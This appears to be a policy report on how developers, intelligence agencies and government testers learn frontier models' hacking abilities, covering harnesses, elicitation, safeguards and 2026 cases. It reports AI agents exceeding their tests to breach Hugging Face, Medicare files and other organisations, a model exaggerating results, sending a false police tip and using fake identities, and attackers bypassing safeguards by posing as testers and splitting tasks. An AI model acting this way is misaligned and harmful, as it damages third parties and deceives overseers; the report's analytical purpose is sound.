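# Who knows what frontier AI models can do in cyber operations: developers, intelligence agencies and government testers

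## What is there to know about a model's hacking ability, and who needs to know it?

When an AI company finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them, an intelligence or cyber-defence agency must decide whether to use the model in its own work, prepare government networks for attackers who will use it, or both.

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general AI models. A developer usually knows far more about its model than a government agency does, because it trained the model and ran the first tests. Its staff may have worked with the model for weeks before anyone outside heard of it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, contrasts this with earlier technologies, which the United States government knew first-hand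 because it had funded them or helped to develop them. The matter became urgent in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst.

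### Capability belongs to a whole system

Offensive cyber capability is how well a model, with its tools, can find flaws in software, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out the steps of an intrusion. Those steps include reconnaissance of the target, entry, movement across the network, and the theft or damage the attacker wants. A model may be good at some of these steps and poor at others.

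A language model alone only produces text. To attack a computer it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the means to act over many steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists harnesses ranging from light wrappers, which do little more than relay commands and their results, to systems that combine many tools, several models and human feedback. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness and 62.2% for the same model in the best public one. The best harnesses usually also use more computing power and prompts written for the particular test, so the software itself does not account for all of the difference. Because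 the model is old and the test measures coding rather than hacking, the figures only illustrate how large such an effect can be.

A model's measured hacking ability also depends on its computing budget. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a tester normally stops a run after a fixed number of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of raising this limit. It estimated the length of cyber task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the model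 appear to fail at them. Extra tokens are especially useful in hacking because an agent can run an exploit, see that it failed and try again. They brought no gain on a health benchmark, where such feedback is weak. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it may come from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task the models attempted. UK AISI said in an earlier post that the longest task in its cyber suite was 12 hours, though that may have changed.

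Safeguards such as refusal training, filters and account checks limit what users can obtain from a model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes three points at which developers often test: before any safeguards, to find the model's maximum ability; after safeguards, to see how much harmful help still gets through; and close to release, to catch late changes. The same model can therefore look dangerous in one of a company's tests and harmless in another, with both results correct. Ordinary customers use the model with its safeguards on, but a spy service that stole its parameters could adapt them for its own purposes.

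For these reasons, no model has a single capability figure. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the test set-up applies only to one testing configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over computing budget and stating the rules of the test alongside it.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from UK AISI, describes techniques that include improving the prompts, giving the model access to a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. UK AISI cites research estimating that such methods improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The elicitation gap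 is the difference between what a test shows and the best the model could do with more skilful or better-resourced elicitation. Nobody can measure this gap exactly, because that would require knowing the best possible result. But testers can check whether scores are still rising when the budget runs out. If they are, the reported score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

How much elicitation is enough depends on who might use the model. A petty criminal may have little skill and little money for tokens, whereas an intelligence service has plenty of both. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, argues that an attacker can concentrate an expensive model on one part of one target, while a defender may be unable to afford the same effort across every system it must protect. If this is right, a defender needs to know what the model can do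 on a high budget, even if it could never afford to run the model that way itself.

### Four things a party can know

Knowledge of a model's hacking ability has four separate parts, and a company or agency may have some of them without the others:

1. that the model exists;
2. how it scores in tests;
3. how it performs against real targets;
4. what users are doing with it.

The simplest of these facts is that the model exists, and it is also the easiest to keep secret. A developer can use a trained model inside the company before announcing it, and an agency that has never heard of the model cannot ask to test it. An agency that knows about the model at least has a reason to ask and a date to plan for.

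Test scores come mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden string of text, and from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that solutions to public exercises may have been in the training data, and that the model receives a clear objective that a real attacker would often lack. It also concedes that developers use such different methods to draw out their models' abilities that their results are hard to compare. An agency with scores from two companies may therefore be unable to tell which model is better at hacking.

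Published research cannot be relied on to fill the gap either. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that test language models and found that the median paper used a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time. On a general index of capability, the difference was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing. Their sample covers fields such as medicine, law and coding, with no separate category for hacking, but the lag between experiment and publication affects any research on models that companies replace every few months.

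Performance against real targets differs from both. Real networks have people watching them, unusual configurations and consequences for mistakes, whereas a cyber range may have no defenders. Withers judged in September 2025 that models' results in controlled tests exceeded their practical usefulness in operations. He was writing before Mythos, about models that struggled with long sequences of steps, so applying his judgement to the models of 2026 would require new evidence. One way to get it is to have models attack a faithful copy of a working system. UK AISI did this with several frontier models in a test environment whose defences and detection systems matched those of its own live systems, and every model found something worth patching. A network's owner can run this experiment on its own systems, but learns little from it about the network of a foreign ministry or a power company.

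The developer is best placed to see how its model is used, because requests to a model on its own service pass through its computers. But an attacker can disguise those requests by describing an intrusion as a legitimate security test or dividing it into innocent-looking pieces. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. The victim and investigating agencies see the attack itself, but often find no sign of which model the attacker used.

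### Information asymmetry

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. In the familiar case here, a company knows its model's scores and an agency doesn't. CSET describes critical information about frontier capabilities as held inside private companies. Companies have reasons not to share it, because competitors would also want to see it and reports of harm damage a company's reputation.

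Agencies can also know things that developers don't. They hold intelligence about foreign hacking groups and have long experience of defending sensitive systems, and CSET argues that AI companies would manage their risks better if they had more of this knowledge. Agencies cannot share some of it without exposing a source or a method, and they may also want to keep a capability secret while they work out a response. A developer may therefore know precisely how its model performed on a cyber range but not how closely that range resembles the networks that matter to an intelligence service. Each side would need part of the other's knowledge to judge how the model performs against real targets.

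### Briefing, access and competent testing

Officials sometimes say they have "seen" a model, which can mean three different things. One is a briefing, in which the developer explains its own results. The agency learns that the model exists and receives some scores, but it relies on the developer's choices about which harness, budget and tasks to use and what to leave out.

Access means the agency can run the model itself, and there are different levels of it. The agency may be able to send requests through the ordinary commercial service, with safeguards on. It may receive a version with safeguards removed, perhaps with details of how the company trained and tested it. Or it may be able to inspect the model's internal workings. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement under which a developer gives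 the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, the selected organisations that receive a model ahead of the public.

To test a model competently, the agency needs access to it, people who can build a good harness, enough computing power to see where the scores level off, realistic targets and time to investigate failures. Without these, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains, scores that stay flat as the model gets more computing power may mean that the extra power does not help, or that the rules of the test gave the model no opportunity to use it. A weak tester would report low capability in both cases.

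Even a competent test does not guarantee that anyone will act on the results. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome. The account is hedged and partly anonymous, so it shows only that this may have happened.

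### The parties and their purposes

Developers need to know how well a model can hack to decide whether it is fit for release and which safeguards it requires. Most set thresholds in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these thresholds had converged by January 2026 on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that conducts an entire attack without human help. OpenAI's highest level, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own. The frameworks generally include little about what a highly skilled, well-funded attacker could do with a model. A government hacking unit is that kind of attacker, so a developer can thoroughly assess whether a model is fit for release without finding out what an intelligence agency needs to know.

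The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for American signals intelligence and for the security of classified systems. It may want to use a model to find flaws in a foreign network, and it must also assume that foreign services will use similar models against American networks. Under the order, NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under a presidential memorandum signed three days later, NSA's AI Security Center is to work with industry on protecting data centres and AI technology, and national security staff in general are to receive broad access to the most advanced models.

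United States Cyber Command conducts military operations in cyberspace and defends the Pentagon's networks. Withers estimates that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which he sees as one reason cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A commander would want to know whether a model shortens that preparation, and how often it fails or damages something outside the target. A tool that fails one time in five is a much bigger problem for a military unit whose operation must coincide with others than for a criminal.

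The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, helps to defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. Its tasks in the Federal Register text include issuing binding instructions to civilian agencies and helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It therefore needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do, early enough for slow-moving organisations to patch their systems. It also needs to know whether a model is useful to a hospital with no security specialist, which scores obtained by experts do not measure.

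The Commerce Department's testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. Since autumn 2026 its name has been the one that titles its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents about its work use CAISI. The centre is industry's main government contact for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including hacking, and works with the military and the intelligence agencies on methods. Its purpose is to measure models and help set standards. The agencies that conduct operations or defend networks must work out for themselves what its measurements mean for them.

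UK AISI does comparable work in Britain. Its purpose, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It runs no offensive operations and, like CAISI, has no direct power to regulate. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that a state body has an advantage over a private testing firm because it can bring national security expertise and information into its evaluations. Transformer reports that UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defence and helps them respond to attacks. The centre has to turn findings about a model into advice that network owners can follow, such as which products to patch first and how many days they have to do it.

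## What does a developer know before any government does?

A developer spends weeks or months learning how well its model can hack, and for much of that time no one outside the company can run the model.

### From training to release

During training, a developer saves and tests copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints or snapshots. The scores give it a rough idea of how strong the finished model will be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, mentions early signs in training that the model would have very strong general capabilities.

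Staff then start using the model in their own work and discover things that nobody had designed a test to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. By morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. Developers' thresholds are meant to catch two things, one of which is a model that makes an unskilled person dangerous.

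Developers also work with versions that ordinary customers never receive. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards, for some of its risk evaluations. Its later models come in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that these are the same underlying model and their scores differ on tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic can run both and compare them, but when Fable refuses a task, a tester who has only Fable can't tell what the model would have done without the refusal.

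Once customers have the model, the company also holds records of what they ask it to do. Anthropic's November 2025 report on a hacking group it labels GTG-1002 shows what such records can contain. Anthropic judged that the group worked for the Chinese state. It reported that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations in September 2025, and broke into a small number of them. The hackers posed as a security firm running defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

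A victim of this campaign could have found the intrusion in its own logs, but not the cover story, the division of labour between people and machine, or the other targets. A test before release could not have revealed that a state's hackers were using the model, even if it had shown that the model could perform each step. Outsiders cannot easily check the 80 to 90% figure because the evidence is in Anthropic's records. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, reports that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have also used advanced agents at every stage from reconnaissance to data theft.

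Developers' records of how their models are used have gaps. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, but some vetted security customers with existing agreements that it store none of their data may keep those agreements for now. Each developer also sees only the activity on its own service, so if a group divides its work between two developers' models, each developer sees only part of that work.

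### How long the lead lasts

Outsiders may not learn that a company is using an unannounced model internally until something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model that the company has never publicly named played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The institute does not explain how it reached this figure. Its one dated example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Because o3 had already been announced, those four months do not show how long a model stayed secret.

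The time that developers have held other models before release varies widely. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among models that companies appear to have used internally before release. The institute's figure of two months falls within this range, but it measures how far ahead the model's abilities were, not how long the company held it. A company might hold a model for six months and find that a rival has released an equally good one in the meantime.

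The lead may also be growing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that some uses are too risky to offer to customers but still valuable inside the company. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and the question was about AI research rather than hacking. The researchers also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case because it has never released a model.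 The America First Policy Institute says that the government has no view of the company's capabilities. The institute considers undisclosed models a loophole in Executive Order 14409, whose early-access provisions cover models that a developer plans to release.

Open-weight models limit how long this knowledge stays private. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Any agency can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes without asking a company's permission. If the two-month estimate is also right, outsiders, including hostile intelligence services, can study a given level of hacking ability about six to nine months after a developer first has it.

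The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, which compares general ability rather than hacking, puts open models' lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Models may do better on public tests partly because developers can train for them. On either estimate, a developer's private knowledge of one model loses value within a year, but by then the company has usually trained another.

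### Whom Anthropic told about Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It announced the model publicly on 7 April. At that point, the company's most recent Risk Report, its regular public assessment of the dangers of its models, covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

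In March, between those dates, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true, but staff were already using an early version of a model that was very good at exploiting them. An official who relied on the statement would have had an outdated picture of what the company had. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the statement had seen the new results.

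Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to attack Firefox users. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of a program's execution on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so on none.

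An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior officials across the United States government on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any external release (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). Anthropic gave Platformer a similar account and named CISA among the agencies it had briefed (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings in Britain too. "Before any external release" could mean any day in the six weeks before the announcement, so these statements don't show how long Anthropic's staff knew more than the government. Most of them also come from the company itself. Anthropic also gave the model to government organisations and other outside groups for testing, so some officials had more than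 a briefing.

Private firms also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A security engineer at one of these firms could run the model on the firm's own code, which someone who had only been briefed about it could not do.

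Even after the announcement, much of the evidence stayed private. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws found so far, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched flaws, the company published a hash, a short code computed from a document. When the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April. Until then, readers have to trust the company. The flaws would also interest an intelligence agency, which could use an unpatched flaw to break into systems that run the software.

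Agencies with less access to Anthropic relied on its account of the model. On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) warned the state's public bodies about the model. The bulletin draws on Anthropic's statements, press reports and material from security companies, and repeatedly uses phrases such as "Anthropic reports" and "Anthropic claims". It also dates the limited release to 14 April, a week later than Anthropic's documents do. Its advice to patch faster and secure remote access was sensible whether or not the claims were accurate, but the bulletin gave hospitals and water companies no independent reason to believe them.

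### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI published its judgement of GPT-6 Astra sooner, and before it was sure. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards according to a model's abilities, classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

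OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company concluded the night before, after several days of tests and assessments by experts, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model. The post contained no scores, and agencies could not learn from it what the model had done to worry OpenAI.

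The evidence came 25 days later, on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

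These results are impressive, but an outsider cannot confirm the verdict from them. The first condition requires exploits in "many" well-protected critical systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, both unnamed. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the whole investigation, so the unpublished part may contain the evidence needed to confirm it. The published benchmark results also come from Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, rather than from the ordinary product.

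In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, an agency might have offered to help with the missing tests. By September, when OpenAI said Astra had reached that level, governments had to prepare for a model that the company released two days later. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the intervening weeks, and the document announcing that Astra was Critical also said the safeguards were good enough for release. A government that learned both from that document had little time to question either claim before the release.

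### Does the developer know best?

A company may misjudge a model even though it has access first. When Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. The company investigated each claim and usually found a real but smaller contribution, such as the model reliably carrying out a method that a person had specified. These claims were about AI research, but staff could similarly overestimate a model after seeing an impressive exploit in the first week of use. An agency briefed early may therefore hear claims that the company later corrects.

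Developers also underestimate their models. Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Mythos Preview with thinking mode off and effort at the default level, though it did give the model a separate thinking tool. To search for unknown flaws, it used a simple harness that placed the model in an isolated computer with the program's source code, gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and let it work. The outside testers who ran the model on cyber ranges reported that its performance was still rising when it reached their token limit, so their scores were lower bounds. Anthropic also found that its grading of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, had marked some correct solutions wrong. A well-funded intelligence service might therefore get more from the same model than its developer did.

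A company can also change its judgement after release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents during cyber tests, which it had since disclosed.

A company may not report honestly what it knows. It has a reason to exaggerate, because a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is easy to sell to anyone who uses one of those systems. Anthropic charges participants in Project Glasswing $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they have used the credits it promised. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Anthropic's latest valuation had topped $900 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

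Comparisons between companies can also favor the one that publishes them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cyber test called CyScenarioBench and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. But according to a note under the table, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so Mythos could have scored higher because its tasks were easier.

Understating a model's abilities became more tempting in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including its trusted partners. The department reportedly acted because users could get around the safeguards, not because Anthropic had described the model as dangerous. Another company could still conclude that modest claims attract less attention from officials. Reaching a threshold in a company's own policy also brings delays and extra security work, which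 gives it another reason to understate ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both made announcements that were to their own disadvantage. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale even though, by its own account, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. This is some evidence that the two companies do not deliberately understate what their models can do, but they still chose when to speak and which results to publish.

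Independent tests are a better check on Anthropic's account, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests broadly support it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on attacks with many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Anthropic's system card describes similar limits. Outside testers saw the model complete a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial control network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports of flaws,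 and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The larger claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the remaining reports being equally good.

### Was Mythos a surprise?

If cyber ability improves steadily, an agency can estimate what a secret model will be able to do without seeing it. Meserole told Congress that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. He pointed out that researchers in early 2025 had predicted a score of 87% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. Models had also been finding previously unknown flaws for almost two years. They found one in a 2024 government competition and 15 in a 2025 Berkeley study, and a Google system found about 20 that summer.

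Anthropic is one of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, yet *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's exploit development a "step-change". In testing, the researchers were most worried by the model's ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. Meserole's evidence is mostly about repairing software and finding flaws. Progress there may well have been steady, though an increase from 20 flaws to thousands in under a year would be a very steep trend. The Firefox results concern exploitation, where successes jumped from 2 to 181 between one model and the next.

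Anthropic's index of general ability also starts rising faster at Mythos Preview, though how much faster depends heavily on the method. The company attributes this to advances by its human researchers and says it cannot publish the details, though it gave more of them to outside reviewers. An official projecting the trend forward would therefore have to guess whether those advances will also speed up the gains in the next model.

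In a letter, more than 100 security experts called the Mythos models "not uniquely good". That claim compares Mythos with rival models, so it could be right even if Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors. There is good evidence for it. By the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a version of GPT-5.5 had solved one of UK AISI's complex cyber ranges, and according to Meserole it had the highest success rate per token across a variety of autonomous tasks. One reply is that a dangerous ability is no safer because two companies have it, and another is that three weeks matter to a defender who is patching systems. But if the models are close in ability, an agency that cannot test one company's model can learn a good deal about it by testing a competitor's.

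A trend is less useful for predicting dates. The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. An agency that followed such figures could have expected a model like Mythos Preview sometime in 2026, but it would not have learned from them that Anthropic's staff had been using one since 24 February.

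## How late do governments learn what models have already done?

Governments can learn about a model's abilities from its actions as well as from tests, but in 2026 they often found out about those actions months later. The table lists the main cases. A blank cell means that accounts of the case give no date.

| Event | Developer learned | A government was told | The public was told |
|---|---|---|---|
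| From April: Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations during tests | | | 30 July |
| May: Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | | | September |
| 18 June: an OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | August | 10 September | |
| Summer: OpenAI agents probe United States government websites | | | By 25 September |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 20 July | By 22 July (United Kingdom) | 16 July (the attack); by 22 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
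| 18 July: an Anthropic model sends a false tip to police in Philadelphia | About 28 September | | |
| Anthropic models find a theoretical attack on lattice encryption | | Before 30 November | 30 November |
| AI companies find an undisclosed weakness in current encryption | | By 2 December | 2 December (its existence only) |

### When the developer did not know either

In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent opened the files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the delay between breach and notification at 84 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 44 to 74 of those days, and then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A law requiring companies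 to report quickly could shorten only the second period, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found.

The files were on a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, so government logs may have recorded the breach from the first day. By early December, Australia planned to create a regulator, according to a headline in LBC's *'Do not ignore this'*.

Anthropic said that the false tip its model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, or until about 28 September. The police had presumably received the message, and Anthropic could have found out that its model had sent it, but apparently neither connected the message to the model during that time.

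Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A company with this many records can have evidence of an incident that none of its staff have read yet.

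The British government was looking into the attack by 22 July. *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) described it that day as the first known case of a model breaking out of a test by itself and hacking another company. It may have been the first known outside the companies, but Anthropic's models had been entering outside organisations' systems since April, Gemini had done so in May, and OpenAI's agent had opened the Medicare files in June. The attack would have looked like an isolated event to an official who relied on public information in July.

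Eight days later, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed its own cases, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case was then between 91 and 120 days old. Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its harness and operations. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests, the test machines were connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic may have reviewed its records because of what had happened at OpenAI. That would explain the timing, but the dates alone do not prove it.

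Google's case is harder to interpret. The company took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It may have discovered the breach only in September, which would mean it needed better monitoring. But if it had known for some time and said nothing, it needed an incentive to disclose the breach sooner.

Evidence can be lost during these delays. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. On that schedule, Services Australia had six days left to save its logs from 18 June when OpenAI notified it. The companies that Gemini entered in May would have lost theirs before Google's confirmation, unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves. An intelligence agency called in after the logs were gone would have to rely on the developer's account of what the model did.

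Nobody has a complete count of such incidents. A TechRadar writer found roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. He puts the total number of documented cases at probably more than 80, but he doesn't show how he arrived at this figure, and his company works in security, so it is best treated as a rough guess. Any such list also makes the delays look shorter than they are, because it can't include incidents that companies still haven't found.

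A government that runs a model itself may be the first to learn what it has done. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that in July UK AISI found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. Officials did not have to wait for Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic did not give the institute the next version, Mythos 5.1, to test. The company did not explain the decision or link it to the July findings.

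### The export controls of June 2026

In June the United States government acted quickly, but its evidence covered only part of the problem. After a demonstration that users could bypass the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June that placed export controls on the models. Anthropic cut off every user and objected to the controls. The department lifted them in two steps, on 26 and 30 June.

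A successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without the safeguard, whether anyone has already used the same method, and how soon the company can fix it. Anthropic was in the best position to answer all three questions. It tests versions of its models without safeguards, and it could check its records for other users who had tried the same method. The department had the demonstration and the legal power to act on it. If Transformer's account is right, CAISI also had its own test results, but they had little influence on the decision.

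This would mean that Anthropic and the department each held part of the evidence, and that the department's part was divided internally. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the risk small, and officials could not check its view without running their own tests. But the department could not tell from a bypass alone whether it was an emergency or an ordinary defect. The quick reversal could mean either that Anthropic fixed the problem or that the department changed its mind.

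The Medicare breach happened on 18 June, while the controls were in force. Officials in Washington were dealing with what users might do with one company's models. Neither they nor OpenAI knew that another company's agent had just opened a foreign government's files.

### The cryptography discoveries

On 3 December the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the security of cryptography. The statement, reported by Channel NewsAsia, followed a meeting between the administration's AI task force and six companies. It repeated an assessment that federal agencies had published the day before. By then officials knew of at least two discoveries, only one of which was public.

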